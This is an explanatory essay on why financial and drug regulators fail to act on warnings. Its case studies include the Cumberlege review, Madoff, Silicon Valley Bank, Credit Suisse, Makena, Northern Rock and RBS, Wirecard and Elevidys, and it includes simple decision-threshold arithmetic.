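Warnings from patients are harder to assess, because one person's account of an injury seldom shows what caused it. In 2018 the British government asked Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords, to find out how the health system had responded to reports of harm from three products. Over two years, her team heard from hundreds of patients and families (Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, 2020). The review called the health system, including its regulators, "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive" (quoted in *The Independent Medicines & Medical Devices Safety Review (The Cumberlege Review)*, Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2020). The three products had different risks and benefits, so the reports about each required a different response.

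Primodos was a hormone pill that doctors used as a pregnancy test. More than 1.5 million women received it before it left the market in 1978, according to a parliamentary debate on the website Streetguide. Families blamed it for miscarriages and birth defects, but scientists still disagree about whether it caused them. Roughly 2% of babies have a serious birth defect, so if a million of the women were pregnant, about 20,000 of their babies would have had one even if the pill was harmless. Individual reports therefore could not show whether the pill was to blame. But a urine test could also detect pregnancy, without exposing the baby to anything. Women would have lost almost nothing if regulators had withdrawn a safe pill, so even a small chance of harm was reason enough to withdraw it. In 1967 the paediatrician Isabel Gal published a study linking hormone tests to spina bifida, and Cumberlege's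 team concluded that the tests should have been withdrawn then.

Sodium valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and for some patients nothing else works as well, so withdrawing it would do serious harm. Nobody disputes that it can cause malformations and learning disabilities in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Doctors had known of some of these dangers for decades, yet many women said nobody had told them. The right response was to make sure every woman taking the drug knew the risk.

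Surgeons implanted pelvic mesh to treat prolapse and incontinence, and it left some women in constant pain. Many said their doctors had dismissed their symptoms. Nobody kept a full register of the operations, so regulators could not work out what proportion had gone wrong.

A year after the review, members of Parliament debated a motion that criticised ministers for failing to acknowledge its recommendations on Primodos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review* (2021). England now has a Patient Safety Commissioner, as Cumberlege had proposed. The commissioner's *Hughes Report* (2024) set out ways to compensate people harmed by mesh and valproate, but did not cover Primodos.

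### Five steps at which a warning can fail

Before a regulator acts on a warning from outside, somebody has to receive it, recognise that it matters, send it to the right people, verify it and decide what to do. Many complaints about mesh went no further than the surgeon, so the regulator never received them. Call-handlers at the FCA often did not recognise that a fraud allegation mattered if the product was unregulated, and no official would take responsibility for the anonymous letter about LCF. Most of the complaints about Madoff got as far as verification. With Vioxx and Propulsid, the FDA had received and examined the evidence, and the problem was what it decided to do.

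Suppose each of the five steps works 80% of the time. Only 33% of sound warnings will then lead to action (0.8^5). Six such warnings about the same firm would still have a 91% chance of producing action at least once, if their outcomes were independent. The complaints about Madoff were not independent, because they all depended on staff who did not check trades with outsiders, so a seventh complaint would probably have failed too.

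Officials also seem to have wanted too much evidence before checking. The threshold for action, F / (F + M), is much lower for a check than for an accusation, because asking DTC about a broker's shares does almost no harm to an honest broker. If a check costs $100,000 in staff time and could prevent $10 billion in losses, it is worth making even when the chance of fraud is only 1 in 100,000. An agency can't check every case above that threshold, but Markopolos's arithmetic implied a far higher chance that Madoff was a fraud.

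The consultants who studied the SEC's examinations made 37 recommendations, and the examination office agreed to all of them. Staff were to assess each tip within 30 days, record who dropped a tip and why, and begin any examination within 60 days. When someone made a specific allegation of fraud, examiners were to confirm a sample of trades or balances with an independent source, a rule that would probably have exposed Madoff by itself.

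### Paying for tips

Markopolos also urged Congress to reward people who report fraud to the SEC, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme to do so. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30% of what the agency collects. An outsider's own analysis can count as original information, so submissions like Markopolos's could qualify.

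The SEC received about 27,000 tips under its whistleblower programme in fiscal year 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It refused awards to 275 others. In 2024 it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The total varies a lot with a few big cases, such as one worth $98 million in 2024. Advocates warn in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that refusals will discourage people from coming forward, but there is little sign of that so far. Excluding two people who sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025, the number of tips rose from less than 11,000 to about 15,000.

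Whistleblower rewards mainly help with the first step, by bringing in information that a regulator would not otherwise receive. But the SEC already had "more than ample information" about Madoff, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). A good whistleblower can also help with verification. In one 2025 case, an informant explained complicated transactions to the staff and told them which witnesses and documents to look for. In the Madoff case, Markopolos offered the SEC more evidence in 2006, but the staff turned him down.

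More tips also mean more sorting. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in 2025, almost 19% more than the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC announces 2025 enforcement results*. Another law firm, Outten & Golden, points out that the SEC had fewer enforcement staff to read them.

Suppose 1% of 15,000 tips describe a serious fraud, and a first reading picks out 80% of those and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest. Staff will have about 860 tips to pursue, only 120 of which (14%) describe a serious fraud. Investigating each for 100 hours would occupy about 50 people for a year. If a day's work on each, such as requesting records from DTC, could eliminate most of the false alarms, four people could do these checks in a year. Quick checks are therefore more useful to a busy agency than longer study of the tips, though many frauds have no equivalent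 of DTC's records.

The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. Ignoring everyone who keeps sending tips would be riskier, because people with real warnings also persist. Markopolos complained three times over five years, and the caller who warned the FCA about LCF rang at least 15 times.

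## Problems found by supervisors and not enforced

Unlike the SEC's examiners, who never understood what Madoff was doing, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had told Silicon Valley Bank in writing about dozens of weaknesses. They had the power to restrict the bank, but they were still drafting an enforcement agreement when it failed in March 2023. Economists use the term "forbearance" for a regulator's choice not to use its powers against a firm it knows is in trouble.

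### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers therefore had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

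Bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 24% less once new bonds pay 4.5%. A bank gets its money back if it holds the bond for the full ten years, but it has to sell at a loss if depositors want their cash sooner. On 8 March 2023, after a year of steep rate rises, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

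Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own part in the failure. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and 12 were of the urgent kind. But only seven of the 31 were about the risks that destroyed the bank, while 13 were about computer systems and data security. Six of the seven, dated 2 November 2021, concerned liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money. The other, on interest rates, came on 15 November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed.

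Examiners had seen the interest-rate problem much earlier. The bank regularly estimated how much value it would lose if rates rose, and the estimated loss had exceeded the bank's own limit on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* shows that the breaches were evident in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Examiners mentioned some of the weaknesses behind the breaches in advisories and conversations, neither of which obliges a bank to act.

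In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank dealt with the breaches by changing its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. Suppose a bank has $90 billion of deposits and $100 billion of bonds that lose 5% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, especially if they stay a long time. If the bank assumes they will stay two years, they gain about $1.8 billion and its overall loss is $3.2 billion. If it assumes four years, they gain $3.6 billion and the loss is only $1.4 billion, although the bonds and deposits are the same. Silicon Valley Bank had little evidence for its new assumption. Its supervisors had heard about the plan in January but recorded no concern, and they postponed a thorough examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

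The bank did something similar with liquidity. From July 2022 it had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. By its own test, it was about $18 billion short at the end of August. In October it changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the requirement by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew this and planned to look into it in 2023. The Fed's reviewers concluded that the bank had apparently broken a regulation by falling short, and that it would have been appropriate for supervisors to issue an urgent finding.

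### A new team and an old rating

The Fed supervises banks with more than $100 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones, and Silicon Valley Bank passed that size in early 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco then set up a new team that was planned to grow from about eight people to 20. But the old team was still finishing its annual review, and in July 2021 it rated the bank's parent company satisfactory on every measure.

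By that autumn the new team thought the company's governance might deserve a "deficient" rating. The team and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, partly because the satisfactory rating was only a few months old. That rating was weak evidence, because the previous examiners had spent over 40% fewer hours on the bank in 2020 than in 2017, even though it was growing rapidly. In Boot and Thakor's model of banking, regulators delay to hide their own mistakes, but here the new team was reluctant to downgrade a rating it had not given.

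The San Francisco Fed had the formal authority to change ratings, but in practice its staff sought agreement from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Board staff also graded San Francisco's supervision, which gave the examiners another reason not to act without their agreement. For 2022, Board staff graded its supervision of large banks "Strong".

Supervisors finally downgraded the bank on 17 August 2022, its first downgrade since at least 2017. Under the Fed's rules, supervisors should by default respond to a deficient rating by seeking a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement in which a bank promises to fix its problems. Staff in San Francisco, two divisions of the Board and the Californian regulator had to review the draft, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. The memorandum was still unfinished when the bank failed, after more than seven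 months of work.

A faster memorandum might not have saved the bank, because by August 2022 its bonds had already lost much of their value. The delay in 2021 probably mattered more, since the bank could then have sold its bonds or insured against higher rates at little cost. The supervisors could have insisted that the bank respect its own limits without predicting how fast rates would rise, which few people expected in 2021.

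### The dispute over blame

Silicon Valley Bank's managers removed its protection against rising interest rates in 2022 because they were more worried about lower profits if rates fell. Nobody seriously defends them, but people disagree about why the Fed did not stop them. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, though it let the Fed apply them from $100 billion. The Fed then loosened its own rules in 2019 under Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision. It had already raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

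The 2023 review, which Quarles's successor Michael Barr oversaw, partly blamed these changes. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. It would also have had to report $1.9 billion less capital. That is a small part of its losses on bonds, because the bank had classified most of its bonds as investments it would hold to maturity, and neither set of rules counted losses on those. Staff also told the reviewers that under Quarles they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, although no written policy required this.

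Critics of the review put less weight on the law. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) blamed supervisors for issuing long lists of findings without ranking them by importance, and for taking no enforcement action on known breaches.

In 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since 2025, hired the consulting firm Starling to investigate SVB's collapse again. On 18 September she announced its first conclusions, that supervisors had known or should have known about the main dangers by March 2022, and that a long-standing "culture of risk aversion" had led some to think it safer to do nothing unless they were certain (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). Bowman said neither the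 2018 changes nor any instruction from Quarles had caused the delay.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Fed of trying to "rewrite history". Senators had already complained, in a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman herself had voted for the 2019 changes. Bowman did not release the full report in September. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the early findings as mainly an assessment of three previous government reviews.

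Both accounts describe supervisors who waited for too much proof, so they overlap more than the argument suggests. Bowman is probably right that the habit is older than 2018, since David Beim found much the same fear of dissent at the New York Fed in 2009. But her point that Quarles had left the post by October 2021 proves little, because staff said the higher burden of proof still influenced their decision not to downgrade the bank that autumn. An old habit also doesn't account for the effect of the higher threshold, which kept the bank under a small and inexperienced team while it grew.

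Bowman also said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings the Fed had issued to the bank since 2019 addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. But the Fed's list of findings includes the seven on liquidity and interest rates. She may have meant that in those findings the Fed criticised how the bank measured its risks but did not tell it to reduce them, which would be a fair complaint.

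### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, when the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy it. Credit Suisse's supervisor, FINMA, had been far more active than the Fed. From 2012 it conducted 43 enforcement investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and completed 11 proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, according to Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse*. Between 2018 and 2022 it made 108 on-site inspections and found 382 problems, 113 of which it rated high or critical.

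In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA cited these numbers as proof that it had exhausted its legal powers. Banking Dive reports that FINMA asked for new powers, including the power to fine banks and to hold senior managers personally responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry partly agreed with FINMA, concluding that the bank's leaders had defied the agency for years and that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis (Swiss Parliament, 2024).

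But the inquiry also criticised a 2017 decision to relax the bank's capital requirements. According to Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024), this concession hid the bank's true condition and prevented timely correction. FINMA could have refused it, so it had not used every power it had. Fines probably would not have changed the bank. Credit Suisse paid American authorities about $2.6 billion in 2014 for helping clients evade tax, and almost $475 million to American and British authorities in 2021 over loans to Mozambique, but the scandals continued. The 382 problems in five years are better evidence that the bank was not improving than that supervision was working.

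### Makena

Drug regulators face a similar problem when they approve a medicine on condition that the company does more research. Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows a company to sell a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients live longer or better. Patients get promising drugs years sooner, but the company is already selling the drug and may be in no hurry to finish a trial that could end those sales. According to RAPS, these trials often run late, and when one fails, the FDA has mostly relied on companies to withdraw the drug voluntarily.

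The FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth, on 3 February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early, 37% of those on the drug gave birth early again, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The FDA also wanted proof that the babies were healthier. The results of the confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies of those on Makena did no better.

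In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre, which had approved Makena, proposed withdrawing it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The company argued that most women in the second trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and according to JD Supra it offered to limit the drug to high-risk women and run another trial. The trials did differ in this way, which was a reason to study the drug further but not to keep selling it. The FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market. The agency withdrew approval on 5 April 2023, four years after the second trial had failed and 12 years after the drug was approved.

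The main cause of this delay was the formal hearing, which the law also required before the removal of more dangerous drugs such as Propulsid. Officials defending their own approval can't explain the delay, because the centre that had approved Makena was trying to remove it. The company could keep selling Makena while it contested the removal, which exposed women to side effects for no proven benefit.

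Congress changed the law in December 2022, too late to affect this case. The FDA can now require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA can take action against those that do not pursue it diligently. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval through a shorter procedure instead of a formal hearing. The company can still object in writing, meet the commissioner or a deputy, and in some cases have outside advisers consider the matter. Withdrawal is now quicker, but the FDA still has to decide to begin it.

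### Prompt corrective action

American banking law goes further and requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is what would remain for a bank's owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took risks with what they had left, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by how much capital they have. It uses several ratios, and the simplest is capital as a share of total assets.

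| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of shares or a merger |
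| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

In the crisis that began in 2008, more than 300 banks failed over about three years, costing the deposit insurance fund roughly $60 billion. GAO concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses, and that most of the banks subjected to it either failed or stayed in trouble.

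A bank's capital falls only after the bank records its losses. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital looks healthy, even if it has made $6 billion of loans that nobody will repay. When it writes them off, it has $2 billion of capital and $94 billion of assets, a ratio of 2.1%. It drops from the top category almost to the bottom in one step, so supervisors have no time to use the measures meant for the categories in between. Washington Mutual was still officially well capitalised on the day it closed. The thresholds also give banks a reason to manipulate their figures, as IndyMac did when it backdated new capital.

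The law would not have helped with the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse either. Supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company their highest rating for capital in August 2022. Loyens & Loeff note that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements but still lost the market's confidence.

### Judgement or fixed triggers

A fixed trigger can be based on something other than capital. For example, a regulator could automatically restrict any bank that leaves a serious finding unresolved for a year. This rule would also restrict many sound banks. Whether it would still be an improvement depends on how willing supervisors are to act on their own judgement.

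Suppose 100 banks have such a finding and 15 of them will fail unless the regulator steps in. As before, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. Good examiners can pick out 25 banks that each have a 48% chance of failing, which leaves 75 with a 4% chance. If they act only on the 25, they restrict 13 sound banks and miss three bad ones, for a total loss of 40. An automatic rule restricts all 100, including 85 sound ones, for a loss of 85. Judgement therefore does much better than the rule if the examiners act on it. But if acting also brings them a loss of 4 through embarrassment or trouble with their superiors, they will wait until the chance of failure passes 50%. No bank reaches that level, so they will do nothing, and the loss will be 135.

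On these figures, an automatic rule does worse than supervisors with good judgement but better than supervisors who are reluctant to act. Choosing between a rule and judgement would be easier if the rule could rely on warning signs that appear before capital falls. Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity test eight months before it collapsed, and it had been breaking its interest-rate limit for years. But a bank that knows which measure triggers a penalty will try to make that measure look better, and Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions to make its results look better even without an automatic penalty.

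Supervisors can avoid triggers too. The presumption in favour of a memorandum of understanding was a kind of trigger, but it had no deadline and took effect only after a deficient rating, which the supervisors had postponed. If every finding led automatically to a penalty, examiners might write more of their criticisms as advisories.

A compromise is to make action the default and allow exceptions. If a bank had not fixed a serious problem by the deadline, its supervisor would impose a restriction unless a named senior official gave a written reason to wait. The official could still spare a sound bank but would have to take responsibility for it, so inaction would no longer be the easiest choice.

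### American bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has since moved towards clearer responsibility, but also towards fewer and narrower criticisms. Under principles it issued in November 2025, examiners should focus on material financial risks and say exactly what a bank must do to resolve a finding, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*. If a bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, examiners should normally accept this and close the finding.

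The new principles call for more attention to financial risks, which might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where many findings were about computer systems. But they also warn against giving too much weight to management in a bank's overall rating. In August 2022, examiners rated only one of the bank's six components, management, below satisfactory, and the overall downgrade depended on that rating. Under the new principles, the bank could have kept its satisfactory overall rating until it failed.

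Bowman has also cut staff. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported in January 2026 that, according to several people, supervisors had sidelined or removed some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. If examiners expect this, acting becomes riskier for them personally, and they will wait for more proof, the habit Starling's review criticised.

The changes that followed the review address that habit more directly. Examiners now send monthly reports of unresolved concerns straight to senior officials. In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take charge of supervision, which the 12 regional Fed banks now carry out. She said the Fed's many committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. If one person must answer for each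 decision, a draft should be less likely to circulate for seven months. But that person could quickly decide to do nothing, and none of these changes sets a deadline for the Fed to act on an unresolved finding.

The Fed also plans to consider raising the asset thresholds for stricter rules and adjusting them every five years for inflation and economic growth. This would stop banks from facing tougher rules just because prices rose. It would not help supervisors keep up with a bank that triples in size in two years. They would need to start preparing before the bank reaches the threshold. Federal Reserve staff said they held off on doing so with Silicon Valley Bank because policymakers did not want them to apply large-bank standards early.

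## Political pressure and duties to promote the industry

Federal Reserve staff held back from acting on problems at Silicon Valley Bank partly because they believed policymakers wanted them to. Governments often want regulators to hold back because they hope for investment, cheaper credit or quicker access to medicines. Voters may want these things too, which makes government pressure harder to condemn than company pressure, but it can lead regulators to neglect warnings just as badly.

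### Light-touch supervision in Britain

Before 2008 the British government saw mild regulation as one way to attract banks from around the world to London. Parliament had told the Financial Services Authority (FSA) to consider the industry's international competitiveness, and ministers repeated the message. The FSA board's report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), quotes Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promising "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in May 2005. Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained the same month that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA had six people supervising HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world, and its chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure Blair that the agency used only a fraction of the staff that American regulators assigned to banks of similar size.

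The first big failure was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender whose customers queued to withdraw their savings in September 2007. Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided to give the bank the lightest supervision available and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. From January 2005 to August 2007, supervisors held only eight regular meetings with the bank. The FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008 that the team was too small and had paid too little attention to the bank's business model. Nobody had kept a record of some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome, as Langton (2008) reported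 in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*.

At that point the FSA still blamed how its staff had carried out the policy. Its board reaffirmed the policy itself, which made a bank's own directors mainly responsible for its soundness (Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision*). The government then had to put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to prevent its collapse in October 2008. The FSA's position became untenable when its board later found that the RBS supervisors, who had met the bank 511 times in less than four years, had mostly done what the FSA asked of them.

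The FSA team supervising RBS had only seven people at the start of 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half full-time staff in October 2007, for a bank with 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries. In February 2007 the FSA merged the team with the one for Barclays. Both banks then bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, so the same few people had to follow both bids. The one person who covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays left that September and was not replaced until the following April.

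The FSA also offered a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to firms that cooperated and seemed well run. RBS received one, and the number of issues supervisors wanted it to address fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. That October, RBS and its partners bought ABN AMRO. The inside information ABN AMRO had given RBS in April amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". Just after the deal closed, the FSA sent RBS's board an assessment of the bank's main risks that left out the acquisition.

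The board's report says that if the FSA had proposed much tougher supervision before the summer of 2007, it would almost certainly have faced complaints that it was harming London. This is a guess about proposals nobody made, from an organisation explaining its own failure. Political pressure can't be the whole explanation, because regulators in many countries believed that financial innovation had made banks safer, and the international capital rules were far too weak. By the stricter definition of capital adopted after the crisis, RBS had about 2%, and a bank like it would need 9.5%. American agencies had many more examiners than the FSA and still missed the danger. Pressure from ministers best explains the small size of the FSA's supervision teams, because McCarthy presented the low numbers to Blair as an achievement.

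Hoban, a minister in the next government, used the report in his *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury* to blame the "political dogma" of the previous Labour ministers. But in 2007 a policy group set up by his own Conservative party had proposed deregulating mortgage lending, so a Conservative government would probably not have asked the FSA to be stricter.

### The return of competitiveness duties

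By June 2011 the FSA's team supervising RBS had 23 people. When Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013, it made the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, responsible for the soundness of banks and dropped the clause on competitiveness.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 brought back competitiveness as a stronger duty. The FSA only had to consider it, but the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority must now advance the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy as far as they reasonably can, and report on how they have done so. This objective is secondary, so they cannot neglect their main ones, such as keeping banks sound, to pursue it. Many other British regulators have had to consider economic growth since 2017, and in 2024 the government extended that duty to the regulators of energy, water and communications.

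In January 2025 the PRA postponed international capital rules by a year, to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about American plans, along with competitiveness and growth. The decision was defensible and public, and it did not involve ignoring evidence about a particular bank. The duty to promote growth is more dangerous in unannounced decisions, such as whether to press a profitable, fast-growing bank for more information. Ranking growth second protects the public only if officials notice when it conflicts with safety. Before 2008 hardly anyone at the FSA saw a conflict, because officials there believed that lightly supervised banks were stable.

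### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in September 2018. The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and on 30 January 2019 it reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Two days later, the markets regulator, BaFin, began investigating whether the company's critics were manipulating the market.

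On 18 February 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. (Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) On 29 March the Financial Times questioned whether much of the revenue Wirecard reported from partner companies existed. Twelve days later BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists. These dates come from the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), which examined how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts.

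On 15 February 2019 BaFin did ask the private panel that made the first check of listed companies' accounts in Germany to examine Wirecard's. The panel did not look at the partner companies until October, although the newspaper had reported in April that three of them supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit. The panel then waited for a special audit that Wirecard had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The panel told Wirecard of its first findings of error the next day, 16 months after BaFin's request.

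BaFin had some reason to suspect short sellers, because an anonymous group had published a damaging report on Wirecard in 2016 and the share price had plunged. But short sellers can profit from exposing a real fraud as well as from inventing one, so BaFin could learn very little from suspicious trading about whether Wirecard's accounts were true. It could have investigated the accounts as hard as it investigated the short sellers. As in the Madoff case, checking them required someone to ask the banks directly whether the money was there.

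### Ministers, share dealing and national champions

BaFin answers to Germany's finance ministry. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, the International Monetary Fund warned in 2016 that government and industry might influence BaFin indirectly, because the ministry approved its budget and internal organisation. ESMA found that BaFin had reported to the ministry on Wirecard often and in detail, sometimes before it acted, which gave ministers a chance to object. The reviewers saw no evidence that the ministry had done so, and BaFin had sent most of the reports on its own initiative. But the reviewers had no full record of telephone calls between the two, which weakens their finding.

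The reviewers also found that a few members of BaFin's market abuse team, who had access to inside information, had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and the first half of 2020. A superior checked each trade, but BaFin kept no up-to-date list of what its employees owned. BaFin told the reviewers that none of the staff who supervised Wirecard directly had traded. In January 2021 it reported one employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider dealing.

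BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, criticised ESMA for not examining BaFin's treatment of the journalists. ESMA was also badly placed to judge the ban on short selling, because it had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in 2019.

There is no evidence of an order from the ministry, and it is more likely that officials and politicians wanted to believe in Wirecard. Germany had produced few large technology companies, and Wirecard had replaced Commerzbank, a bank founded in 1870, in the share index. Its loudest critics were a British newspaper and foreign investors, so criticism of the company could look like an attack on Germany. Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke up for Wirecard's expansion plans on a visit to China in September 2019. She later told a parliamentary inquiry that she had no reason at the time to suspect serious irregularities.

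A false accusation against a national champion, a company whose success reflects on its country, would damage the country's standing as well as the firm. A government therefore sees a larger F in the threshold formula F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false accusation and M is the harm from missing a real fraud. But M is larger too, because a fraud at a famous company ruins more investors and discredits the whole market. A regulator that counts only the increase in F will set its threshold too high for the firms that could do the most harm.

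In 2021, Germany replaced BaFin's president and passed a law that gave the agency direct power to investigate companies' accounts and restricted share dealing by the agency's own staff. BaFin still answers to the finance ministry.

### Elevidys

The political reaction to one FDA safety decision came after the agency had acted. The decision concerned Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that wastes boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. A single infusion gives muscle cells a gene for a shortened version of the protein they lack. By June 2024 the FDA had approved it for patients aged four and over, though approval for those who could no longer walk depended on a further trial. Peter Marks, who then led the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, had overruled reviewers who doubted that it worked.

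In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced the deaths of two boys who could not walk and who had died of liver failure after treatment. It stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk. On 17 July the press revealed a third death, of a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta therapy (Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*). That therapy used the same virus as Elevidys to carry its gene. The next day the FDA suspended several of Sarepta's trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then gave in a few days later (AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025)).

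Families of boys with Duchenne wrote to the FDA and copied in their representatives. *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows* (News India Times) reports that Senator Ron Johnson passed their concerns to the health secretary, the FDA's commissioner and President Trump, describing the issue as patients' right to try a treatment. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks and had earlier studied the revolving door at the FDA. By 30 July Prasad had left the agency (Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025)). Politico, citing four anonymous sources, reported that Trump had pushed for Prasad's removal and that the health secretary and the commissioner had opposed it (relayed in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025)). Prasad returned ten days after leaving.

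Meanwhile the FDA had recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. It explained that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil had turned out to be unrelated to the drug, according to CGTLive's *FDA Gives Sarepta Green Light*. His death was not one of the three that had prompted the request. But none of those three patients was a Duchenne patient who could still walk, so the evidence for stopping treatment in that group had been weaker from the start. In November the FDA (2025) added a boxed warning about liver failure, withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk, and ordered Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year.

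The new label matches the FDA's position on 18 July, when it told Sarepta that only patients who could walk should receive the drug. So politicians did not keep the drug on sale for a use that the agency considered too dangerous. The FDA's request to stop all shipments went further than its later review supported, but a short pause was reasonable because doctors cannot undo an infusion and most patients would lose little by waiting a few weeks.

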